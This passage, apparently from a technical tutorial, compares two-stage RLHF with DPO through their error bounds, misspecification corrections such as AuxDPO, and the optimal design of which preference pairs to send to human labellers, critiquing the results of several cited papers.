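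The bounds differ because the two-stage proof treats the loss as proportional to the reward error, while the DPO proof uses the squared error. The second-order argument from the previous section gives d/(βn) for both methods. Nika and colleagues also state lower bounds of the same order as their upper bounds. For two-stage RLHF, a lower bound of order √(d/n) cannot hold at fixed β when the methods share well-covered features, because the second-order upper bound falls below it for large enough n.

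**Dimension.** The conclusion about the number of features still holds. If the compared responses come from the reference model and have similar rewards, and the policy stays close to that model, the gap is about d/(βn), where d is the number of features in the likelihood that each method fits. With n = 140,000 comparisons and β = 0.5, the gap is about 0.06, as before, if DPO fits 4,096 policy features, but only 0.011 if the reward model needs 768. Nika and colleagues expect such differences mainly in tasks with several steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy. They extend the bounds to deterministic tasks of this kind.

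Since the DPO bound contains 1/β, they recommend setting β in proportion to √(d_P/n), which gives a rate of √(d_P/n). They note that two-stage RLHF can set β to 0 but DPO cannot. The difference is real, because DPO's implicit reward is zero for every policy when β = 0. But with a small positive β and shared features, both methods have the same gap.

The factor Λ_P in the DPO bound should be squared because the gap depends on the squared error in the weights. Each factor of that error gains one Λ_P when converted from the data-covariance norm to the ordinary norm. Poor coverage therefore harms DPO as much as it harms two-stage RLHF with the same features.

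After t optimization steps, the bound for two-stage RLHF has an added term of (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β, and the bound for DPO has an added term of (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t. These terms suggest that DPO converges more slowly when β is small, but they are only upper bounds. The paper's step size for DPO is proportional to 1/β², the scaling that makes DPO's optimization path match that of reward fitting.

If the true reward is not linear and the best linear reward is off by up to ε_app, the two-stage bound grows by 2ε_app. The DPO bound grows by the smaller of 2ε_app and a term proportional to β·KL(π_θ*‖π*), where π_θ* is the best log-linear fit to the optimal policy π*. Nika and colleagues suggest shrinking β at the rate 1/√n to remove the KL term, assuming the divergence stays bounded.

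That assumption fails in the three-response example with mostly A–C comparisons, where a small β makes DPO choose A almost always, while the optimal policy chooses B. The divergence of DPO's policy from the optimal one is about 1/β, so β times the divergence stays near 1. These terms are also only upper bounds. With shared features, the two methods return the same policy whether or not the reward is linear.

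### A sparse reward that requires a dense policy

Even with the same number of features, the reward can be simpler than the policy. A reward model scores a finished response, while a language model generates each token before the rest of the response exists, so its token probabilities must account for how good the likely continuations are. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes the policy harder to learn and explains why a small reward model can be adequate for a much larger policy. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

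Their example uses two-token responses. The direct reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. The second token's features also include a bonus that depends on the first token through a vector of d weights, u. Because the features of the finished response already include the bonus, the reward model has only k nonzero weights left to learn. The policy must account for the bonus when it chooses the first token, so its weights are the sparse ones plus u, and in general all d are nonzero.

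| Method | Squared error in the data-covariance norm, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Reward model, best set of k features | k·log(d)/n |
| Reward model, ℓ1 penalty | √(k·log(d)/n) |
| DPO, maximum likelihood | d/n |

With d = 4,096 and k = 100, k·log(d) is about 832, so the reward model in the first row needs about a fifth as many labels as DPO, ignoring constants. All three rates assume that the correct weights for the second token are already known. The first row also uses the infeasible search over feature sets described earlier.

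The ℓ1 penalty is feasible, but the theorem does not show that it beats DPO. The penalty's bound is below d/n only for n up to about 20,000, while the lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d² log d, or about 140 million.

The lower bound also does not cover every estimator, although the paper claims it does. The learner can compute u without labels, from the known features and reference model. DPO could then penalize departures from u instead of from zero, leaving only k weights to learn, and the paper's lemmas for shifted penalties would give the sparse rates. Two-stage RLHF needs no such correction, because its second stage works out the effect of the second token by optimizing the policy. The example therefore shows that two-stage RLHF can replace some labels with computation, which is useful when human judgments are the main expense.

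For the loss in J_β, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of order √(k·d·log(d)/n) for the two-stage method with the best k features, and a lower bound of order d²/n for DPO. With the numbers above, the two-stage bound is smaller only when n is below about 83 million, where the DPO bound does not apply. For fixed β, the second-order argument improves the two-stage bound to k·d·log(d)/n, which restores the two-stage method's advantage by a factor of about five. A remaining weakness is that the proof of the DPO lower bound constructs the vocabulary after the estimation error is known, so the bound does not describe a task fixed in advance.

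They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety data set, once with a reward head and once with DPO. When labels were scarce, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward at judging both overall quality and safety. This agrees with the theory but does not show that sparsity was the reason, since the two models also differed in their output layers.

### Corrections for a misspecified policy

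Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every labelled response to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. A constraint keeps these numbers from absorbing everything by allowing only adjustments that would not change the direction in which two-stage RLHF first moves the policy away from the reference.

In the three-response example, the constraint requires equal adjustments for A and B. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of −0.5 times (1, −1, 0) and an adjustment of (1.5, 1.5, 0). AuxDPO therefore gives w = −0.5/β for any mix of comparison pairs that connects all three responses. With β = 1, its expected true reward is 1.20, compared with 1.42 for two-stage RLHF. The two methods agree when β is large, which is the case the theory covers.

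The constraint is harder to interpret when the policy is a language model. It has one equation per policy parameter, and there are usually far more parameters than labelled responses. Unless the responses' gradients are linearly dependent, the only solution is to set every adjustment to zero, which reduces AuxDPO to ordinary DPO. In practice, a penalty enforces the constraint only approximately, so the result can depend heavily on the penalty's strength.

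The reported gains are nevertheless large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, and tested it on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on other MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants but not with two-stage RLHF, so the results do not show how much of the difference between DPO and two-stage RLHF AuxDPO removes.

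Other variants address different errors. Liu, Shi and Sun describe DRPO, a doubly robust method from 2025 that combines a model of people's preferences with a model of the reference policy. It is consistent if either model is correct, and its suboptimality depends on the product of the two models' errors. They also mention a distributionally robust version of DPO, which optimizes for the worst case over a range of changes in preferences. Neither method can recover information about responses that nobody compared.

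### Choosing a method

1. **Compare the fits.** Train a reward model and a DPO policy on the same labels, and measure how well the explicit and implicit rewards predict held-out choices. Scale the regularization and step size for β as described above. If the predictions are equally good, DPO is the simpler choice. If the reward model predicts clearly better, use it for two-stage RLHF. If DPO predicts better, the reward model is probably too limited.
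2. **Check whether the mix of pairs changes the result.** Refit DPO after doubling the weight of one kind of comparison. If the policy can express the reward, the estimates should change only by about as much as sampling noise allows. A larger change suggests the problem in the three-response example, and a more flexible reward model may help.
3. **Count the features and the labels.** Estimate d/(βn) for each method, using the effective number of features if many directions hardly vary. If this is too large for the policy but acceptable for a smaller reward model, two-stage RLHF needs fewer labels. A sparse reward head is worth trying too, if it predicts held-out choices as well as the full one.
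4. **Compare the prompts.** If the labelled prompts differ from those in deployment and the policy has limited capacity, two-stage RLHF can optimize on the deployment prompts. First collect some labels on those prompts to check that the reward model is accurate there.
5. **Check coverage before training with either method.** Use the coverage procedure given earlier. If it flags many of the pairs that the policy is likely to choose between, changing the method will not help, and the developer should spend the next part of the budget on comparisons of those responses.

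## Choosing which comparisons to collect

Human judgments are slow and expensive compared with generating responses, so a developer can generate far more pairs than people could judge and then choose which ones to label. The task is to divide a budget of n labels among the candidate pairs so that the estimate is accurate where it matters. In the two-feature example, a better division improves the estimate of the worst-covered weight as much as 50 times more labels would. The gains in published tests range from almost nothing to a little over threefold, and most of those tests used a simulation or a reward model instead of people.

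A design gives each candidate pair e, with feature difference z_e, a share w_e of the labels. The shares determine the matrix

Σ(w) = Σ_e w_e z_e z_eᵀ,

which becomes the data covariance Σ_D once the labels are in. If the rewards in each pair are nearly equal, the covariance of θ̂ is about 4Σ(w)⁻¹/n. No single design makes this covariance smallest in every direction, so the developer needs a criterion.

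### Three criteria and a theorem

| Criterion | Rule for choosing the shares | Quantity it minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | maximize det Σ(w) | volume of the confidence region for θ |
| G-optimal | minimize the largest z_eᵀΣ(w)⁻¹z_e | variance of the least certain reward difference among the candidates |
| A-optimal | minimize tr Σ(w)⁻¹ | average variance of the weights |

In the two-feature example, let w be the share of labels on pairs that differ in correctness. The determinant is w(1 − w), the worst squared coverage is the larger of 1/w and 1/(1 − w), and the trace is the sum of the two. All three criteria are optimized at w = 1/2. Changing the mix from 990 labels on correctness and 10 on length to 500 on each reduces the standard error for length from about 0.63 to 0.089, while the standard error for correctness rises only from 0.064 to 0.089. Getting 500 labels on length with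 the original mix would take 50,000 labels in total.

The criteria don't always give the same design. If we halve the unit of length, so that the length pairs differ by 2 instead of 1, the A-optimal design changes to 667 and 333 labels. The other two designs stay the same because they don't depend on the features' units.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D- and G-optimality select the same designs if the candidate differences span all d dimensions. A design then maximizes the determinant exactly when it minimizes the worst squared coverage, and that minimum is d. The worst squared coverage cannot be below d, because the average squared coverage, weighted by the design's own shares, is tr(Σ(w)⁻¹Σ(w)) = d. A D-optimal design reaches d because moving labels towards pair e changes log det Σ(w) at the rate z_eᵀΣ(w)⁻¹z_e − d, so if any pair had a squared coverage above d, moving some labels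 to it would increase the determinant.

With n labels on evenly matched pairs, the standard error of every candidate reward difference is therefore at most 2√(d/n). For d = 4,096 features and n = 140,000 labels, this is 0.34. Some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct pairs, however many candidates there are.

### Computing the shares

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm finds a D-optimal design by repeatedly moving labels to the pair with the worst coverage.

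1. Compute z_e for every candidate. Start with equal shares on d pairs whose differences are linearly independent.
2. Compute the squared coverage z_eᵀΣ(w)⁻¹z_e of every candidate, and let g be the largest value.
3. Stop if g is close enough to d, for instance below 1.05d.
4. Otherwise, multiply all shares by 1 − a and add a to the share of the worst-covered pair, where a = (g/d − 1)/(g − 1). This step size gives the largest increase in the determinant. Return to step 2.
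5. If s pairs have positive shares at the end, multiply each share by n − s and round up. The total is then at most n labels.

With 990 and 10 labels at the start, g is 100 and a is 49/99. The share of length pairs becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 49/99 = 0.5, so one step reaches the optimum. Larger problems take many steps, but each step can update the old coverages with about d multiplications per candidate, plus d² for the inverse.

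Rounding works only if s is well below n. With 4,096 features, the upper limit on s, d(d + 1)/2, is 8.4 million pairs, more than almost any labelling budget. If s is too large, the developer can draw pairs at random with probabilities equal to their shares, or reduce the number of features first.

### The first designs for human feedback

Two papers from 2024 brought these methods to RLHF. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) choose which questions to send to people, who rank all K answers to each. They extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to lists, showing that under the best design, the squared coverages of all the pairs in a list sum to at most d. Their method, Dope, computes D-optimal shares for the questions, collects rankings and fits a Plackett–Luce model by maximum likelihood.

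They illustrate the benefit with L questions, where all but one compare answers along the same direction. The squared coverage of the remaining direction is L under uniform sampling and 2 under the best design. They prove that, with n rankings, the squared errors in any list's reward differences sum to at most order K⁶(d² + d log(1/δ))/n. Part of the K⁶ factor comes from Zhu and colleagues' loose bound for full rankings, and using the sharper noise bound derived earlier reduces the factor to K⁴.

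Dope's bound on the number of wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially with the number of rankings, n, but contains a factor of e^d, where d is the number of features. With 36 features and a reward gap of 0.1, the bound becomes informative only after at least 130,000 rankings, even ignoring its constants. In experiments, Dope needed only a few hundred rankings to match the lowest ranking error of the best alternative.

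| Data | Features | Queries with Dope | Queries with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 400 questions with 4 answers | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| Nectar, 2,000 questions with 5 answers | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic, 2,000 questions with 2 answers | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

For the two real data sets, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the recorded preferences and used it to simulate the feedback. The assumption of a linear reward therefore held by construction, which favors any method that relies on it.

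*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) studies pairwise comparisons and bounds the greedy policy's largest loss on any prompt. With d features, n labels, and feature and weight vectors of norm at most 1, the loss under a nearly D-optimal design is at most of order d/√n, up to a logarithm. The paper also proves that every method loses at least order d/√n on some problem. It has no experiments, and the constants in its upper and lower bounds are far apart. With 4,096 features, the upper bound falls below 2, the largest possible loss, only after about 70 billion labels.

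This number is larger than necessary because Scheid and colleagues use a tail inequality meant for pairs chosen in response to earlier labels, although their design does not depend on the labels. The bound for fixed pairs can be used instead. Multiplying it by the worst coverage, √d, shows that the loss is at most (√3/γ)√(d(d + log(1/δ))/n). This removes the logarithm from their bound, and the new bound falls below 2 after about 1.1 billion labels.

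Their algorithm also needs a different starting point. It initializes Frank–Wolfe with equal shares on all candidates, and each step shrinks these shares but never makes them zero. After rounding up, every candidate goes to the annotators at least once, so the algorithm excludes none of them. Starting from d pairs, as in the procedure above, avoids this.

Another of their results shows why the developer should gather the pool first. Suppose prompts arrive one at a time and the developer must choose a pair for each before seeing the next. If the responses to every prompt but the last differ only along one direction, and the responses to the last differ only along another, the developer has only one label from which to learn about the second direction. In their example, that label is wrong 12% of the time and a wrong choice incurs a loss of 2, so the expected loss is 0.24 no matter how many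 prompts came before.

### Pairs with predictable labels

Both papers give every label the same weight, whatever its feature difference z. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the information in a label is σ′(⟨θ*, z⟩)zzᵀ, where the weight σ′(⟨θ*, z⟩) depends on the unknown θ*.

A design based on zzᵀ can favor pairs whose labels carry little information. Suppose correctness has a weight of 2, most candidate pairs differ by one unit of correctness, and one pair differs by five. The design assigns all the correctness labels to the five-unit pair because its squared difference is 25 times as large. But a label on an ordinary pair carries about 92 times as much information, because the five-unit pair has a reward difference of 10 and its better response wins 99.995% of the time. If people judged the five-unit pair 1,000 times, there would be a 96% chance that the better response won every time,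 in which case the estimated weight would be infinite.

Criteria that lead to the same design when the slopes are equal can lead to different designs when they differ. With the true weights (2, −0.5), the slope is 0.105 for pairs that differ by a unit of correctness and 0.235 for pairs that differ by a unit of length. The D-optimal design still puts 500 labels on each kind of pair, because the slopes only multiply the determinant by a constant, and the standard errors are 0.138 for correctness and 0.092 for length. Minimizing the larger standard error instead takes 691 labels on correctness and 309 on length, which makes both standard errors 0.117. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem still holds, but for the vectors √σ′·z, so it applies to the variance of a reward difference multiplied by its slope.

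The simplest response is to ignore the slopes, as Dope does. Every slope lies between γ and 1/4, so a design that minimizes the worst or average variance under this linear approximation has at most 1/(4γ) times the variance of the best design. This factor is 2.4 when LB = 1, which may be acceptable, but about 100 when LB = 3.

A plug-in design replaces θ* with an estimate from a pilot sample and applies the same algorithm to √σ′·z. This removes most of the loss if the estimate is good. A poor estimate can make the labels in some direction look more predictable than they are, so the design collects too few comparisons in that direction. A developer can guard against this by placing a lower limit on the estimated slopes σ′.

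### Choosing pairs as labels arrive

An adaptive rule refits θ̂ after each label or batch and uses it to choose the next pairs. The algorithm by Liu, Shi and Sun that selects pairs and annotators together is one such rule. For a single annotator, the pair that most increases the determinant is the one with the largest

σ′(⟨θ̂, z⟩) · zᵀH⁻¹z,

where H is the total estimated information so far. In their batch version, the algorithm takes the pairs with the highest scores all at once, and these may be near copies of one another. Updating H after each selection avoids the duplication. It needs no new labels, because H depends on the labels only through θ̂.

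Shen and colleagues tested a plug-in rule of this kind on small neural-network reward models, with the last layer's features as z. In each round they drew 500 prompts with 10 responses each, giving 22,500 candidate pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000 of them. They compared eight selection rules on the responses of three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the D-optimal rule, or by a version that also counts the information already collected, ranked held-out responses best and varied least between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent refitting helped.

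The rules that did worse use only part of the information formula. Choosing the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50% uses the slope but not z, so it can select two nearly identical responses, and comparing them gives almost no information. Maximizing the determinant of the sum of the matrices zzᵀ leaves out the slope. The labels in these experiments came from published reward models, and there is no accompanying guarantee for the neural network.

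Choosing comparisons based on earlier labels can bias the results. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and a developer collects a second comparison only if A loses the first. A then wins its only comparison half the time, wins one of two a quarter of the time, and loses both a quarter of the time. Its average win share is 62.5%, although each judgment was a fair coin flip. The labels are no longer independent given the pairs, so step 4 of the proof of the error bound fails.

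The proof can be repaired because each label's surprise still has mean zero given everything that came before it. Sums of such terms form a martingale, and a 2011 inequality by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári bounds them. In the notation of the earlier proof, with nλ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖g‖²_{A⁻¹} ≤ (1/n) · ( ½ log(1/δ) + ¼ log(det A/λ^d) ).

The last logarithm is at most d log(1 + 4L²/(dλ)). For 4,096 features, 140,000 labels, L = 1, λ = 1/n and δ = 5%, the right side is about 5,045/n, compared with 1,081/n in the bound for fixed pairs. The noise part of the error bound scales with the square root of these values, so adaptive choice slightly more than doubles it. The inequality also holds for all n at once, so the developer may stop collecting as soon as the error looks small enough.

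Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a confidence set of the same kind whose squared-error bound grows like 1/γ instead of 1/γ², which agrees with the large-sample worst case. When LB = 3, this reduces the squared-error bound by a factor of about 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They also show how to avoid waiting for a person after every comparison. Their algorithm collects unlabeled pairs of trajectories until the determinant of the information matrix would grow by a fixed factor, so the number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. It then selects pairs from the batch one at a time, each time taking the pair that most increases the determinant, and stops once the selected pairs match the determinant the whole batch would have given.

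This greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain in the log determinant. Because the gain is logarithmic, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the best selection multiplied the information in every direction by 100, 63% of the gain would correspond to a factor of only about 18. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, where a program generated the preferences from the task's true reward, the algorithm performed about as well as training on that reward directly and needed far fewer comparisons than the version that collected a comparison for every pair.

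### Designing for the policy

The criteria so far aim at accurate rewards. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs to minimize the loss of the trained policy in the KL-regularized objective J_β. They analyze DPO and select all the pairs before collecting any labels. Their criterion is

tr(I(θ*)Σ_D†)/n.

I(θ*) is the Fisher information of the optimal policy. For a log-linear policy, it is the feature covariance Σ_{π*} from the section on KL regularization. Here Σ_D is β² times the data covariance, because DPO's implicit reward includes a factor of β. Some features, such as those that depend only on the prompt, cancel in every comparison, so Σ_D has no ordinary inverse. The pseudoinverse Σ_D† inverts it only on the directions the comparisons cover.

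For evenly matched pairs, the large-sample formula in that section gives an average gap of 2β times this criterion. Han, Goyal and Ma prove that for large enough n, DPO's gap is, with high probability, at most a constant times the criterion, where the constant depends on the limits on the rewards and features. They also prove that every method's gap, averaged over a prior distribution for θ*, is at least β/2 times the criterion. For linear rewards, the large-sample calculation puts the true constant between 2β and β/(2γ), so the average gaps of designs with similar values of the criterion can still differ by a factor of up to 1/(4γ).

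The two-feature example shows how the criterion differs from G-optimality. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, all rewards are nearly equal, β = 0.5 and n = 1,000. The table gives the average gap for two mixes of deployment prompts.

| Labels on correctness and length | Answers differ in length on 1% of prompts | Answers differ in length on 90% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
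| 990 and 10 | 0.0020 | 0.090 |
| 909 and 91 | 0.0012 | 0.010 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 250 and 750 | 0.0040 | 0.0016 |

The best design labels each kind of pair in proportion to the square root of its share of the prompts, which gives 909 and 91 labels for the first mix, and 250 and 750 for the second. The equal split is never the best of the four, but its gap is the same for every mix of prompts, so it is a sensible choice when the developer doesn't know how people will use the model.

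In the minimization as printed, the pseudoinverse adds nothing to the objective for a direction without data, so putting all 1,000 labels on correctness gives a lower value than any design that covers both features. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the design covers every direction that comparisons can reveal, and the minimization needs the same restriction. The language-model experiments use a ridge term for this purpose.

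For linear features, only I(θ*) depends on the unknown θ*. The plug-in design replaces it with I(θ₀), the feature covariance under the reference policy, which can be computed without labels. Han, Goyal and Ma prove that this design is nearly as good as the best one if the optimal policy is close enough to the reference. For linear rewards, the limit on probability ratios from the section on KL regularization makes this result explicit. If the rewards of two responses to a prompt differ by at most R, the plug-in design's criterion value is at most e^(2R/β) times the best possible value. With R = 1, this factor is 1.5 for β = 5 but 55 for β = 0.5, so the guarantee is useful only when the KL penalty is strong.

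One of their assumptions is also stricter than they suggest. It requires the candidate responses to each prompt to differ along every direction that comparisons can reveal. With 4,096 directions, each prompt would need at least 4,097 candidates. A reward model with a separate score for each response violates the assumption whenever there are two or more prompts. The lemma that bounds the policy's Fisher information from below needs this variation only on average over prompts, so a weaker assumption may well be enough.

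On two synthetic problems, one with a separate score for each response and one linear, the plug-in design did almost as well as the design computed from the true θ*. Uniform sampling was less efficient, especially on the linear problem with few labels. Choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did worst, because it used most of the labels on a few common responses.

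A further linear test had 200 prompts with 16 responses each and 12 features, four of which describe only the prompt and so cancel in comparisons, leaving eight. The plug-in design had the smallest average gap at every budget tested, 4–44% below Dope's and 58–61% below that of ActiveDPO, which selects pairs using the reward implied by the current policy. If the gap falls like 1/n, Dope would need 4–79% more labels than the plug-in design to match it, and ActiveDPO would need about 2.5 times as many labels as the plug-in design. However, ActiveDPO had to choose all its pairs in one batch, so it could not learn between batches, which is its main advantage.

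The next test trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one version, the design selected 175 of 1,000 prompts with two responses each. In the other, it selected one of the 28 possible pairs of responses for each of 175 prompts. In both versions, the design gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference model than the baseline did, over 30 independent runs in the first and 80 in the second. The baseline took the first 175 prompts or the first two responses, which amounts to random selection, so this test does not compare the design with other designs.

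In their largest test, Han, Goyal and Ma used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which people had already labelled. They reduced the hidden states to 128 features, computed the design and sampled 50% or 60% of the pairs without replacement. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's responses with the responses people had chosen. The policy trained on the designed sample had a higher win rate than the baseline at all three sampling temperatures.

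This result is weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, so its standard error is about 2 percentage points. The baseline was the first part of the file, which is worse than a random sample if the file groups similar conversations together. An optimal design for 128 features needs at most about 8,300 distinct pairs, labeled repeatedly, whereas these runs used 80,400 or more pairs with one label each. The reference model had also been trained on the chosen responses from all 160,800 pairs, so the test does not show how well the method would work if the unselected pairs had no labels.

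### When random sampling is good enough

By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, no design can bring the worst squared coverage below d. Dividing the worst squared coverage under uniform sampling by d therefore gives the largest factor by which any design could reduce the number of labels needed for the same worst-case variance, ignoring slopes. This ratio is 100/2 = 50 in the two-feature example. If it is only 1.5, a careful design may not be worth the effort. Mukherjee and colleagues note that uniform sampling often does well on real problems in which the features cover the space almost evenly.

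Choosing comparisons carefully helps less if the developer cares only about average accuracy on pairs like those in the pool. Random sampling gives an average squared coverage of d, the same as the worst case under a G-optimal design. In the example where length matters on 1% of prompts, the best design reduces this average from 2 to 1.2, so it needs 40% fewer labels.

Even when designed pairs are much better for estimation, part of the comparison budget should go to a random sample of pairs for testing. Accuracy on held-out designed pairs does not show how the reward model performs on ordinary pairs.

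### How a design goes wrong

**Poor features.** A design can only balance differences that the features capture. If φ does not register whether an answer is polite, no criterion can select pairs because they differ in politeness. Irrelevant features can also waste labels. D-optimality does not depend on the features' units, so it gives an irrelevant direction that hardly varies as much weight as an important one. If each pair differed along only one of 4,096 directions and 100 of those directions mattered, the D-optimal design would use 2.4% of the labels on those 100. Using the trace criterion or dropping low-variance directions helps, although earlier experiments showed that low-variance directions can carry useful information. If the true reward is not linear in φ, the choice of pairs also changes what the estimate converges to, as it did when annotators disagreed.

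**Outlier pairs.** Squared coverage grows with the square of the feature difference, so designs favor extreme pairs. These may contain garbled text, an answer in the wrong language or an empty response. People judge such pairs easily, but the labels provide little information about which of two good answers is better. The developer should read the pairs assigned the largest shares of labels, remove broken responses and limit the number of labels per pair. The limit also reduces the effect of errors that repeat whenever the same pair is labeled.

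**Pairs people cannot judge.** Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split of the labels means equal rewards, but annotators may be guessing, for example when comparing two long proofs. Suppose they guess half the time and otherwise follow the model. For nearly equal rewards, each label then carries a quarter of the information it would carry without guessing, and the estimated reward difference shrinks to about half its true size. Adaptive rules can make this worse by continuing to select these pairs, which look informative because their predicted outcomes stay near 50%. Shen and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient, but their labels came from reward models, which can score any two texts. A person asked whether a good recipe is better than a good proof may have no basis for an answer. Letting annotators skip pairs, and collecting fewer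 of the kinds they often skip, leaves more of the budget for pairs they can judge.
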